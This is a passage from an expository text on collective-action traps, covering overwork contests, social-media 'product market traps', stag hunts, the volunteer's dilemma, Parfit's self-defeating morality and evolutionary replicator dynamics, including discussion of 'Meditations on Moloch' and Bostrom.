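Employees can end up competing over who works longer. Kovvali and Masur (2025), in *Labor, Leisure, and Law*, imagine a firm with two employees that promises a bonus to whichever of them works longer and takes the money out of the other's pay. Suppose the bonus is $500 and working ten extra hours is as bad for each employee as losing $300. If only one works the extra hours, that employee gains $200 and the other loses $500. If both do, neither gets the bonus, each is $300 worse off, and the firm gets twenty hours of free work. Working longer is still the dominant strategy, because an employee who does so gains $200 rather than nothing if the colleague goes home, and loses $300 rather than $500 if the colleague stays.

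Firms can face the same pressure. A firm that gives its staff evenings off may lose clients to a competitor whose staff answer at any hour.

Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996) argue in *Rat Race Redux* that associates at law firms, the junior lawyers who hope to become partners, work inefficiently long hours. Partners share the firm's income, so they want new partners who are willing to work very hard. They can't observe that willingness directly, so they judge associates largely by the hours those associates bill to clients. An associate who dislikes long hours has a reason to work them anyway, and the firm has a reason to demand so many that only the willing will stay. When the three economists surveyed lawyers at two large firms, most of the associates said they would rather have shorter hours than a raise.

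Law firm associates may work long hours without trying to beat one another. Barlevy and Neal (2017), in *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets*, point out that everyone in the 1996 model eventually becomes a partner. The long hours in that model are wasteful because lawyers spend so much time working just to show what kind of worker they are.

Barlevy and Neal think the long hours are worthwhile. In their model, new associates don't yet know whether they would make good partners, and a heavier workload reveals more of those who would. Good partners are so much more productive than merely competent lawyers that even a planner who wanted the best overall result would give associates a lot of work and dismiss those who fell short. As evidence, they look at lawyers with about ten years' experience in private firms. Those who leave private practice or give up on becoming partners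 work far fewer hours afterwards, although their hourly pay often rises. We would expect this if the long hours had served to identify good partners. But we would also expect it if lawyers had been working late only to impress the partners, so we can't tell from this pattern whether the long hours were worthwhile.

Law firm associates often say they would give up pay for time. In ABA Journal's *Associates in the Trenches*, 84.2 per cent of the 2,377 associates who answered an online survey said they would accept less money for a lower billing requirement. Anyone could choose to answer, so overworked lawyers may have been overrepresented. Bloomberg Law's *Partners, Associates Have Totally Different Views on Long Hours* describes a survey in which more than half of the youngest associates would have made the same trade, whereas most partners seemed to think their own hours were worth it. The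 present arrangement evidently suits many partners, even if associates lose by it.

Many people in other jobs want more hours than they get. In *Work Hours Mismatch*, Lachowska, Mas and colleagues (2023) used records from Washington State and found a substantial mismatch between workers who prefer long hours and employers who offer short ones. Kovvali and Masur claim only that a significant number of Americans work too much, not that the average American does.

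Competition can also harm people who stay out of it. Kovvali and Masur give the example of a city with a limited number of desirable apartments. Some tenants work longer hours to bid more, others do the same to keep up, and the extra earnings go to landlords as higher rent. A tenant who refuses to work longer ends up in a worse apartment than before.

### Products that harm people who don't use them

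The same can happen with a product. If most students on a campus start arranging their parties through an app, a student without it misses invitations that used to arrive by word of mouth. Economists usually assume that a product doesn't affect people who don't use it, which implies that anyone who freely chooses to use it is better off because it exists. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues drop that assumption in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025).

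Suppose a student, Nina, rates her life at 0 if nobody uses the app. If everyone else uses it, she rates her life at −10 if she joins and −40 if she doesn't. Joining is worth 30 to her, so she joins, but the app's existence has still cost her 10. The four economists call this a product market trap, in which people choose to use a product and would be better off if nobody did. The three numbers are related:

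value of joining = value of the product's existence to a user − well-being of a non-user

For Nina, that is −10 − (−40) = 30. People can be in the trap only if not using the product leaves them worse off than they would be if it didn't exist. Otherwise, anyone who disliked the product could avoid it.

This mechanism differs from a contest because there is no prize, and other users may even make the product more enjoyable. Economists say a product has network effects if people have more reason to join as more people use it. Usually this is because having the product gets better, but it can also be because not having it gets worse. A company can therefore attract customers by making it unpleasant not to have its product. For example, iPhones show messages from Android phones in green instead of blue, which makes it obvious who doesn't own an iPhone.

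### What students would pay to have their campus leave

Bursztyn and colleagues tested the idea on TikTok and Instagram in the summer of 2023, with more than 1,000 students from universities across the United States. They also included navigation apps such as Google Maps, because these should do little harm to people who don't use them.

The researchers first asked how much each student would need to be paid to stop using the app for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. Students chose between keeping their accounts and taking various sums of money, which narrowed each student's price to a range of $20. A computer would later draw an offer for a randomly chosen student, who would receive the full offer if it was high enough and would otherwise keep the account. Exaggerating the price could not raise the offer, but it could make the student miss one worth taking.

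Next, each student gave a price for leaving the app if the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at the university to leave. Finally, each student put a value on a four-week break for all of these students, including themselves. One student would decide for the whole group, and the others would get just enough money to make up for their loss. The researchers would call off the break if the deciding student went back to the app.

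| | TikTok | Instagram | Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the main sample | 371 | 235 | 272 |
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| Average payment needed once others have had the same request | $39 | $37 | $41 |
| Average value of the app's presence on campus | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |
| Share of users who put a negative value on its presence | 60% | 46% | about 27% |
| Share of users who would prefer a world without it | 33% | 57% | 5% |

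(The 27 per cent for maps follows from the paper's statistical comparison with Instagram.)

On average, TikTok users wanted $55 to leave by themselves and would have paid $24 for everyone to leave together. Of the students who didn't use TikTok, 83 per cent would have paid to have the others leave, and the average amount was $65. For Instagram, the figures for non-users were 56 per cent and $39, but the sample had only 25 of them.

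About 70 per cent of TikTok and Instagram users still wanted money to leave after the others had been asked to leave too, which suggests that reluctance to go first was not their only problem. Many of them would apparently have liked the whole campus to leave, but would have preferred to keep their own accounts while the others left. If so, they were in something like a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to quit together would be hard to keep.

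When the researchers asked users who preferred a world without the app why they still used it, 76 per cent of those on Instagram and 40 per cent of those on TikTok mentioned a fear of missing out. A third of the TikTok users mentioned addiction.

### How far to trust the amounts

The maps results cast some doubt on the negative averages. Map users valued their own access at $49 but the app's presence on campus at only $17, a drop of $32, even though going without a map app shouldn't make anyone feel left out. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some students may dislike large technology companies or seeing other people on their phones. The drop for Instagram was $53, significantly more than for maps, which is good evidence that Instagram harms non-users. But if whatever lowered the value of maps also lowered the values of Instagram and TikTok by $32, then without that effect the average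 user would value Instagram's presence at about $26 and TikTok's at about $8, both positive.

The Instagram average of −$6 is also too imprecise to show that users want the app gone, because the answers varied so much that the margin of error is about $14 in either direction. The median Instagram user valued keeping the app at $10. For TikTok, the average is clearly negative and the median is −$10.

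When asked directly, only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without the app, although 60 per cent would have paid to remove it from campus. For maps, about 27 per cent would have paid, but only 5 per cent preferred a world without them. Instagram went the other way, with 46 per cent willing to pay and 57 per cent preferring a world without it. The two questions weren't quite the same, since someone might enjoy a month without TikTok on campus and still not want it to disappear for good. Still, given the gap for maps, some of the answers about money probably don't mean what they appear to.

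Some of the students who disliked the apps weren't trapped by other people either. The researchers also asked them to rank three possibilities: only they leave, everyone leaves or nobody does. Being the only one to leave was the first choice of 33 per cent of TikTok users and 29 per cent of Instagram users. These students don't need anyone else to leave, so it's more likely that they stay because of habit or weak self-control.

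The sample may also have contained too many people who were tired of social media. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users who started the survey were willing to take part in the main experiment. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39 per cent preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed.

No campus took the joint break, because it would have required two-thirds of a university's students to sign up. The students asked about Instagram estimated, on average, a 45 per cent chance that it would happen. Those who thought it more likely did not value the app's presence more highly, so disbelief probably doesn't explain the negative values. Even if every student on one campus had taken the break, their friends elsewhere would still have been online.

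In their policy brief *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) accept that college students aren't representative of all users and call for research on the wider population. They also disclose that some of them founded a company, Nomo, that encourages groups of people to take breaks from social media together.

The evidence about other products is weaker. In a survey of 500 Americans, 44 per cent of those who owned something from a luxury brand would have preferred a world without that brand, and 91 per cent of iPhone owners wanted Apple to release a new model every two years instead of every year. The respondents had no money at stake, and iPhone owners may have had reasons unrelated to keeping up with other people.

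### Whether all the users lose

The students' use of these apps does not strictly go against everyone's goals, because many of them want the apps to stay. In the answers about money, 40 per cent of TikTok users and 54 per cent of Instagram users did not put a negative value on having the app on campus. For TikTok, the answers support the weaker claims that most users would prefer a joint break and that the total value to the group would be higher with one.

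A higher total could in principle make everybody better off, as with the factory and the fishery. If the amounts for TikTok are right, the students who wanted it gone could have paid those who wanted to keep it, and both groups would have been better off. This might hold even if the maps results mean that users' answers were $32 too low. Users would then gain about $8 each from TikTok's presence, but the sample contained almost as many non-users, who would have paid $65 each to remove it. For Instagram, the users' average is too close to zero, and the non-users too few, to say whether such a deal would be possible.

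## Failures among people who share a goal or mean well

The contestants, fishers and students of the last two sections mostly wanted something for themselves. The two saints described earlier were unselfish, but they still ended up in a prisoner's dilemma because each cared about different children. People who all want exactly the same thing can't be in a prisoner's dilemma, but they can still end up with a result that none of them wants.

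### When everyone ranks the outcomes the same way

In a common-interest game, all players rank the outcomes identically. The outcome they rank highest is always a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone can only move the group to an outcome that player ranks no higher. In a prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is worse for every player than another available outcome, so players with identical rankings can't be in a prisoner's dilemma.

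A common-interest game may have worse equilibria as well as the best one. In 1980 the philosopher Donald Regan used an example with two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button and can't influence each other. If both press, the world is better by 10. If neither presses, it is better by 6, and if only one presses, by 0. Both pressing is an equilibrium, but so is neither pressing, because pressing alone would reduce the gain from 6 to 0.

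When neither presses, Whiff and Poof are each already doing what is best given what the other does, so telling them to do that doesn't help much. An unconditional rule to press fails because Whiff does harm by obeying it if Poof ignores it. Regan's solution was a procedure in which people first find out who else is willing to cooperate and then do the best they can together. In *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change* (Campbell and Torpman, eds., 2024), Krister Bykvist and Karsten Klint Jensen argue that some real climate problems have this structure. They add that a cooperative attitude isn't enough, and that Whiff has to change what Poof does.

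### The stag hunt

The best-known coordination failure of this kind comes from a passage in Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them take part, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Suppose each hunter gets 4 if everyone hunts the stag, a hare is worth 3, and anyone who hunts the stag without all the others gets 0. The game has two equilibria in which nobody randomises, one where everyone hunts the stag and one where everyone hunts hares. The hare equilibrium is worse for everyone because each hunter gets 3 instead of 4.

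A hunter who thinks that the others will all come with probability *p* expects 4*p* from the stag and 3 from a hare, so the stag is the better choice only if *p* is above 75 per cent. That is easy to reach with one reliable companion and hard to reach with many. If each of the others is 95 per cent reliable, independently of the rest, the figures are:

| Other hunters | Chance that all of them come | Average payoff from the stag |
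|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3.80 |
| 5 | 77% | 3.10 |
| 6 | 74% | 2.94 |
| 20 | 36% | 1.43 |

Hunting the stag is still worthwhile with five others, but not with six. For it to be worthwhile with twenty others, each of them would have to be about 98.6 per cent reliable.

The remedy depends on where the missing 5 per cent comes from. If hunters sometimes fall ill, a party of seven does best to hunt hares, however much they trust one another. If they doubt one another's intentions, talking should help. A hunter who believes the others' promises wants to keep their own, and one who plans to hunt hares gains nothing by lying, since a hare is worth 3 whatever the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a promise is worthless because each player gains by breaking it.

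In 1990 the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil ran a version with seven options. Each player picked a number from 1 to 7, and earnings depended on that number and on the lowest number picked in the group. Each player earned $1.30 a round if all picked 7 and 70 cents if all picked 1. A player who picked 7 when somebody else picked 1 got only 10 cents. In groups of 14 to 16, about a third of the players began with 7 and hardly anyone with 1, but by the tenth round 72 per cent were picking 1. Nobody in these groups could have gained by holding the others down, but one player's low pick was enough to make a low pick sensible for the rest. When the game was played in fixed pairs, 12 of the 14 pairs settled on 7.

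### The volunteer's dilemma

Sometimes one person's effort is enough for everybody, and the group fails because each member leaves it to the others. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann named this the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. Suppose several neighbours notice a gas leak, and a single phone call would be worth 4 to each of them, minus 1 for whoever makes it.

If exactly one neighbour calls, nobody wants to change their choice, and the outcome isn't deficient, because the caller could only do better if somebody else did worse. But every neighbour would rather somebody else called. If they can't confer and nothing singles one of them out, the natural prediction is an equilibrium in which they all call with the same probability. Calling is worth 3 for certain, and not calling is worth 4 unless nobody else calls, so the two are equally good when the chance that nobody else calls is a quarter.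 With *n* neighbours who each stay silent with probability *q*, *q*<sup>*n* − 1</sup> = 1/4. The chance that nobody calls is *q*<sup>*n*</sup>, or *q*/4.

| Neighbours | Chance that each one calls | Chance that nobody calls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 25% |

The theory predicts that more witnesses make it less likely that anybody acts. Each neighbour gets 3 on average, whatever the size of the group, but ten neighbours who drew lots for the job would get 3.9 each on average.

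Goodwill reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If each of ten neighbours cared about all ten equally, a call that nobody else made would be worth 40 to each of them instead of 4. Each would then call with a probability of about 34 per cent, and the chance that nobody called would fall from 21 per cent to about 1.7 per cent. They would be in a common-interest game, and would fail only because they didn't know what the others were doing.

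In experiments, the theory predicts individual behaviour much better than group outcomes. Axel Franzen tested groups of 2 to 101 people in 1995, with a cost equal to half the benefit. In pairs, about 65 per cent of people volunteered, where the theory predicts 50. In the group of 101, about 35 per cent did, where it predicts less than 1. At that rate, a group of 101 would almost never lack a volunteer, although the theory predicts that it would half the time. About 35 people would also bear the cost when only one needed to. Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith found the same pattern in 2017. People volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted, but larger groups went without a volunteer less often, the reverse of the prediction. Their explanation is that people don't calculate exactly, and in a large group even a little erratic volunteering makes it likely that someone will volunteer.

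Richard Philpot and colleagues found a similar pattern in security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. They reported in 2020 that at least one bystander stepped in nine times out of ten, and that someone was more likely to step in when more people were present. The table of probabilities is therefore a poor guide to how often large groups fail, at least when acting takes little effort or risk and the need is obvious.

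### Two parents who love their children

People who mean well but have different goals can be in a true prisoner's dilemma, and Parfit thought ordinary morality often puts them in one. His main example is the two parents mentioned earlier, who have to choose without communicating.

Parfit only ranks the outcomes, but numbers make the structure easier to see. Suppose Carla and David can each help their own child by 3 or the other's by 5. If David helps Carla's child, that child gets 8 if Carla helps too and 5 if she doesn't. If David helps his own child, Carla's gets 3 or nothing. Whatever David does, Carla's child gets 3 more if she helps, and the same is true for David and his child. So both help their own, and each child gets 3, when each would have got 5 if both parents had helped the other's child. Neither parent is selfish, and most people would say that each did what a parent should.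 They would escape the dilemma only if each valued a benefit to the other's child more than three fifths as much as the same benefit to their own.

Parfit found the same problem in many other situations. Parents who fish a crowded lake can each feed their own children a little better by catching more, but if they all do, all the children end up hungrier. If the two prisoners' lawyers choose for them and each puts their own client first, both clients serve longer sentences. Governments that each put their own citizens first can leave all the citizens worse off.

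Prohibitions can cause the same trouble as love. *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat* (Hammerton, 2020) discusses an example devised by Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau. Two people have an urge to kill, and each will kill three children if untreated. Each has a drug that would prevent one of their own killings if they took it, or two of the other person's if they gave it away. If each person's duty is to minimise the killings they commit themselves, each should take their own drug. Each then kills two children, whereas each would have killed only one if they had swapped drugs.

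### Parfit's demand

In Parfit's view, this kind of result refutes a moral theory but not a theory of self-interest, which is only meant to advise individuals. On most views, morality is a collective code for how we should all act, so if each person's moral aims are achieved less well when everyone follows the code, it is a bad code. Parfit rejects the reply that what matters is doing no wrong, however things turn out. He argues that our aims for our children matter in themselves, and aren't rules that exist to test our obedience.

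He therefore proposed revising ordinary morality so that, where it defeats itself, everyone should ideally do what better achieves each person's aims. Carla and David should then help each other's child. Since some people won't do this, he added that each person ought to contribute if they believe that at least *k* people will, where *k* is the smallest number of contributors at which each contributor's children do better than if nobody had contributed.

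The four-player public goods game from an earlier section illustrates the rule if the players are parents who spend their tokens on their children. If only one or two parents give, they end up with less than if nobody had given, but three givers end up with more, so *k* is 3. Under the rule, a parent who expects two others to give ought to give as well, which leaves 24 tokens to spend instead of 36, a sacrifice of 12. Conditional cooperators already do something like this, and the rule makes it a duty.

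Parfit didn't want parents to follow the revised morality in every case. Suppose two strangers each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save either one of their own or three of the other's. If each saves one of their own, two children live, and if each saves three of the other's, six do. Parents who love their children may find it impossible to let one of them die to save three strangers. Parfit thought it better on the whole that parents should go on loving their children this much, even if more children die as a result.

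Hammerton lists several philosophers who argue that the revision is unnecessary because ordinary morality already contains rules that keep it from being self-defeating, and notes that Parfit conceded a good deal to them in 1986. Parfit observed that if the parents could talk, then under ordinary morality they should promise to help each other's child, since that would be the best thing each could do for their own, so his revision makes a difference only when they can't communicate.

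### Budolfson's counterexamples

Budolfson argues that a moral theory can be good even if it is sometimes self-defeating, because morality, self-interest and every other interesting standard of conduct sometimes are. One of his examples is a stampede. Nobody would get hurt if everyone stopped, but anyone who stops alone is trampled and helps no one, so each person ought to keep running.

Another example involves no panic. A thousand people in separate booths choose A or B. If all choose A, each gains 99, and if all choose B, each gains 100. Otherwise, those who chose A gain 10 and those who chose B lose 100,000. Everyone knows all this. Budolfson thinks each person plainly ought to choose A, even though everyone would gain more if all chose B. The arithmetic supports him, because choosing B makes sense only if the chance that all 999 others will do so is above 99.9 per cent. For that, each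 of them must have less than about a one-in-a-million chance of choosing A.

The loss can also be enormous. In a third case, everyone on Earth must name a number in isolation, each facing a sign that reads "One Million". If all the numbers match, everyone gains a millionth of that number in dollars. If they don't, everyone becomes much poorer. The sensible choice is a million, because it is the only number that everyone might name, and it earns each person a dollar. If they had all named a quadrillion, each would have gained a billion dollars.

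These are coordination problems, which Parfit deliberately excludes from his definition of self-defeat. A thousand people who all chose B would also be following morality, so in Parfit's view morality doesn't direct them away from the best outcome, and neither does any other theory that gives everyone the same aim. Budolfson replies that advice has to come before the choice. If each person already has good reason to expect the others to choose A, then each of them morally ought to choose A, and it doesn't help that B would have been right if everyone had expected B.

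Parfit has the better case on the definition. His claim about shared aims is the same as the result that the best outcome in a common-interest game is always an equilibrium, so no example can refute it. Budolfson's cases are stag hunts with extreme payoffs, and they show that morally perfect people can be stuck in a bad equilibrium, which Fullhart calls possible self-defeat. The parents' problem is worse because it would remain even if they could see each other's choices. Carla would still help her own child if she could see David helping that child too, whereas the thousand people in the booths would all choose B if they could see which buttons the others were pressing.

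Budolfson is right, however, that "What if everyone did that?" doesn't settle what a single person should do, because the others may not be doing it. He applies this to pollution. If each of us ought to cut our emissions, the reason must be something more than that we'd all be worse off if nobody did, such as the harm that a person's own emissions cause.

People caught in a bad equilibrium may or may not be to blame for it. Fullhart compares two cases. In one, 100,000 people under a dictatorship wear bracelets, and a revolt will succeed only if all of them take the bracelets off. Anyone who does so when others don't faces torture and execution. Everyone keeps the bracelet on, and no one is at fault. In the other case, two surgeons could save a patient together, but each stays at home with a child who has flu. Each is right to stay, knowing that the other isn't coming. But each would have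 stayed even if the other had been going, and Fullhart blames them both for that. So to judge whether a group failed without any member being at fault, we need to know what the members would have done if they could have relied on one another.

### When people misread one another

A group may also keep up a practice that most of its members privately dislike, because each thinks the others approve of it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. In an office where everybody stays until seven, for example, each employee might want to leave at six and think no worse of a colleague who did, but take the others' late hours as a sign that they would mind. Each then stays too, which reinforces the same false belief in the others. This belief is their only reason to stay, and it would disappear if they all knew what the others thought.

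The largest body of evidence on such misreadings concerns climate change. In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked 129,902 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many out of 100 others in their country they thought would do so. Worldwide, 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent, and another 6 per cent would give less. The average guess was 43 per cent, 26 points too low, and in every country the average guess was below the actual figure. 86 per cent of people said that people in their country should try to fight global warming, and 89 per cent wanted their government to do more.

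When people's guess of the share of others who would give was one percentage point higher, they were 0.46 percentage points more likely to say they would give too. If the guesses caused the willingness, correcting the 26-point error would raise willingness by about 12 points. But willing people may assume that others resemble them, so the true effect could be much smaller.

The gap may also be partly an illusion. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) points out that people tend to underestimate large percentages of any kind, though pulling every guess towards the middle wouldn't by itself bring the average below 50. A more serious problem is that people can say yes to an interviewer without giving any money. In an American sample, those who said they would give 1 per cent donated 43 per cent more to a climate charity than the rest,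 so the answer reflects some willingness to give, but that doesn't show that they would pay 1 per cent every month. If many wouldn't, the pessimists' guesses were closer to the share of people who would actually pay than to the share who said they would.

In autumn 2022, Geiger and colleagues surveyed 3,653 adults in 11 countries and found that people underestimated how many of their fellow citizens think humans are causing climate change, by between 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. Telling some of the participants the real figures had almost no effect on their willingness to change how they live or on their support for government action. It may have made them very slightly more willing to voice their opinion, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Many earlier experiments had reported larger effects, often using invented figures that overstated the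 consensus.

Correcting a mistake of this kind has changed behaviour elsewhere. In 2020 Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues reported that most young married men they surveyed in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home, and that most underestimated how many other men agreed. Men who were told the true figure were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, and months later their wives were more likely to have applied for work. Each of these men could act on the news at once and see the result in his own household. Someone who learns that their neighbours care about the climate still bears the whole burden of anything they do about it and gets almost none of the benefit.

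## Selection without deliberate choice

The office workers who stay until seven and the drivers who cross Braess's link have reasons for what they do. But a population can also reach an outcome nobody would choose even if its members don't reason about what they do. If people copy whoever is doing well, or if those who do badly go bankrupt or die young, some behaviours spread and others disappear, whether or not anybody understands why.

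The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* describes an early example from biology, Ronald Fisher's explanation of why males and females are often about equally common. When there are more females, a male has more offspring on average than a female does, so parents who produce mainly sons have more grandchildren. Males then become more common until the advantage is gone. An equal split can be wasteful. Male elephant seals don't care for their pups, and one male can mate with dozens of females, so a herd of 80 females and 20 males could raise 60 per cent more pups than a herd with 50 of each. But each male in the herd of 80 females would have four times as many pups as each female, so parents of sons would again have the most grandchildren.

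### How cooperators disappear

Suppose the members of a large population meet in random pairs, and each pair plays the prisoner's dilemma from the first section once. Each person always cooperates or always defects. The payoffs are baskets of food, and each type's share of the next generation is proportional to the food it collects.

Let *p* be the share of cooperators. A cooperator gets 3 from meeting another cooperator and 0 from meeting a defector, which averages 3*p*. A defector gets 5 from meeting a cooperator and 1 from meeting another defector, which averages 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Defectors therefore average 1 + *p* more than cooperators. The population average is *p* × 3*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 + 4*p*), which simplifies to 1 + 3*p* − *p*². This average is 3 when everyone cooperates and 1 when nobody does.

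To find the next generation's share of cooperators, multiply *p* by the cooperators' payoff and divide by the population's average. Starting with 1 per cent defectors, this gives:

| Generation | Share of cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 2.97 | 4.96 | 2.99 |
| 5 | 88% | 2.64 | 4.53 | 2.87 |
| 8 | 58% | 1.74 | 3.32 | 2.40 |
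| 10 | 25% | 0.76 | 2.02 | 1.70 |
| 12 | 3% | 0.09 | 1.12 | 1.09 |

Theorists call this process the replicator dynamic. In continuous time, a type's share changes at a rate equal to that share times the type's payoff minus the average payoff. For cooperators here, the rate is −*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + *p*), which is negative whenever both types are present. A population of only cooperators stays that way until a defector appears, after which the cooperators' share keeps falling.

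The defectors' payoff also falls, from 4.96 to 1.12. But their advantage over cooperators grows, from 1.7 times the cooperators' payoff at the start to almost 13 times by generation 12. Only relative payoff affects which type spreads, so a behaviour can take over while making everyone poorer, including those who practise it.

The same equation applies even if nobody dies, provided that people occasionally compare themselves with someone else and switch to that person's behaviour with a probability proportional to how much better that person is doing. A fisher may copy a richer neighbour's net without realising that it works by catching fish that other fishers would have caught.

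Something similar has happened to viruses in the laboratory. When several phages (viruses that infect bacteria) enter the same cell, they share the proteins they need to reproduce, so a phage can defect by making less than it uses. *Evolutionary Games* reports that phages grown at high rates of co-infection gained fitness at first and then evolved to lower fitness. Paul Turner and Lin Chao published the payoffs in 1999, setting the original phage's fitness among its own kind at 1. A rare defector among the originals had a fitness of 1.99, a rare original among defectors 0.65, and defectors among themselves 0.83, so the phages were in a prisoner's dilemma. With random mixing, these figures imply that average fitness would rise to about 1.13 as defectors spread, then fall to 0.83.

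### Two examples from "Meditations on Moloch"

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) applies this kind of reasoning to the whole of civilisation. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, published the essay on his blog, Slate Star Codex, and named it after a god to whom people in the Bible sacrifice children. It describes rivals competing for one thing, such as profit or territory, until one of them finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else of value. Rivals who do the same prosper, and the others die out. The survivors end up in about the same position relative to one another, but without what they gave up. Alexander claims that the process continues until nobody has anything left to trade for an advantage.

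One of his examples is an island that can feed 10,000 rats. At first the rats have plenty to eat and spend their spare time on art. Once the island is full, some rats abandon art to look for food, and more of their young survive. Suppose these rats leave 5 per cent more surviving young than the artists do. If they begin as 1 per cent of the population, they will be half of it after about 95 generations and 99 per cent after about 190. The island still feeds only 10,000 rats, so the extra searching gains the rats nothing as a group.

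This works only if making art leaves the artists with fewer surviving young, and it wouldn't if art attracted mates, for example. It is also unclear whose goals the outcome goes against, since the founders would have hated it but the surviving rats may have no interest in art. Selection can change what the members of a population want as well as what they do, and a group whose members have all come to want the result is not in a deficient equilibrium. People also haven't behaved like the rats, since birth rates have fallen while most countries have grown richer.

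Another example is the owner of a garment factory who would like to pay the workers more but would lose customers to cheaper rivals. Suppose a shirt sells for $10 and costs $6 in cloth and rent and $3 in wages, leaving a profit of $1. An owner who raises wages to $4.50 a shirt loses 50 cents on each one and eventually closes. The factories that remain pay low wages, even if most owners wanted to pay more.

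But an owner who pays $3.50 still makes 50 cents a shirt and can survive, so competition removes only the generosity that a firm can't afford. Higher pay may also bring better work and fewer resignations. Alexander accepts that firms have to attract workers and customers, and that this protects some of what people value for as long as firms need those workers and customers. If the owners never wanted to pay more, the low wages may not be a trap. Shoppers also gain from cheap shirts, so even a real trap for owners and workers would not go against everyone's goals.

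Alexander also says that spare resources, physical limits and coordination hold the process back. He expects technology to weaken most of these protections and thinks the only lasting remedy is a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is powerful enough to suppress all competition.

Some of Alexander's examples involve no selection. The first is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody dies out and nothing gets steadily worse. Wilberg (2025) argues in *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner’s Dilemmas* that Alexander's essay is best understood through the replicator model above. On this reading, its central cases are the rats, the factory owners and cancer, in which freely multiplying cells crowd out cells that do their normal work until the body dies.

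Wilberg replies to critics who point out how much people cooperate that cooperation may last only while resources are abundant. In the model, abundance does slow defectors down. If every payoff were 10 higher, their advantage would be proportionally smaller, though they would still take over eventually. But the villagers of Törbel were cooperating centuries ago, when few people in the Alps had much to spare, so abundance can't fully explain cooperation.

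### A future that nobody values

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument ten years before Alexander in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He considered beings that can copy and redesign themselves, such as human minds running on computers. In one scenario, those that spend time on play, humour and friendship lose out to those that only work. In another, minds hand over more and more of their functions to specialised modules, until the economy is full of complex, efficient organisations but nobody in it is conscious. Human pleasures presumably evolved because they helped people survive or find mates, and nothing guarantees that they always will. Bostrom presented these scenarios as possibilities rather than forecasts, and thought that preventing them might take a worldwide authority able to change which traits succeed.

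The second scenario is an extreme form of the problem with the rats. It conflicts with the goals of people alive now, but it would leave nobody to have goals.

Slower growth also has to lead to elimination, and it might not. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, asks whether good values have a built-in disadvantage in such a competition. A group that cares about more than expansion may grow more slowly, but it can survive if it can defend what it has. One commenter on the talk estimated an about 80 per cent chance that defence will be easier than attack in space, and so expected beings that only expand to reduce the future's value by roughly a fifth. The estimate is a guess, but the point about defence also applies to Bostrom's argument.

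### When cooperators meet each other

Cooperators die out in the replicator model because pairs form at random. Suppose that helping lowers the helper's payoff by *c* and raises the partner's by *b*. In random pairs, helpers and non-helpers are equally likely to meet a helper, so helpers always average *c* less than non-helpers.

Now suppose that each person meets their own type with probability *r*, and otherwise meets someone at random. If the share of helpers is *p*, a helper's chance of meeting another helper is *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*, and a non-helper's chance is (1 − *r*)*p*. The difference is *r*, so helpers receive *rb* more than non-helpers on average. They also lose *c* by helping, so they spread if *rb* is greater than *c*.

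The biologist William Hamilton derived this condition for relatives in 1964, with *r* measuring their relatedness. For full siblings *r* is one half, so a gene for helping them spreads if the benefit is more than twice the cost. Unrelated people can also have a high *r* if they live near others like themselves or can choose their partners.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, *r* has to exceed (1 + *p*)/(3 + *p*). This threshold rises from a third when cooperators are rare to a half when nearly everyone cooperates, because defecting gains a player 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. If *r* is 0.4, the population settles with a third of its members cooperating.

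Geography can have the same effect. In a simple model, people on a square grid each play their four neighbours, add up their payoffs and copy the highest scorer among those neighbours and themselves. Along a straight border between cooperators and defectors, a cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and scores 9, while the defector opposite has one and scores 8, so the defector switches. The cooperator keeps cooperating because its neighbour further from the border scores 12, and the border moves in the cooperators' favour. But a lone defector surrounded by cooperators scores 20, and all four neighbours copy it. Which behaviour spreads therefore depends on how the two types are arranged.

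Repeated meetings also help. With these payoffs, if each round has a better than even chance of leading to another, constant defectors can't invade a population whose members cooperate at first and then copy their partner's last move. Clustering helps less when a benefit reaches everybody. A country that cuts its emissions slows warming for all the others, so cooperating countries can't keep the benefit among themselves.

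Moral values can survive selection too. Avataneo, Norman and Persico, in *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*, model care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity as changes to the payoffs in a game with two players and two choices. They find that all five are evolutionarily stable, meaning that once they are common, rare newcomers with other preferences can't displace them. Like the disappearance of the cooperators, this is a result about a model, and neither result follows from competition alone.

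### Competition between groups

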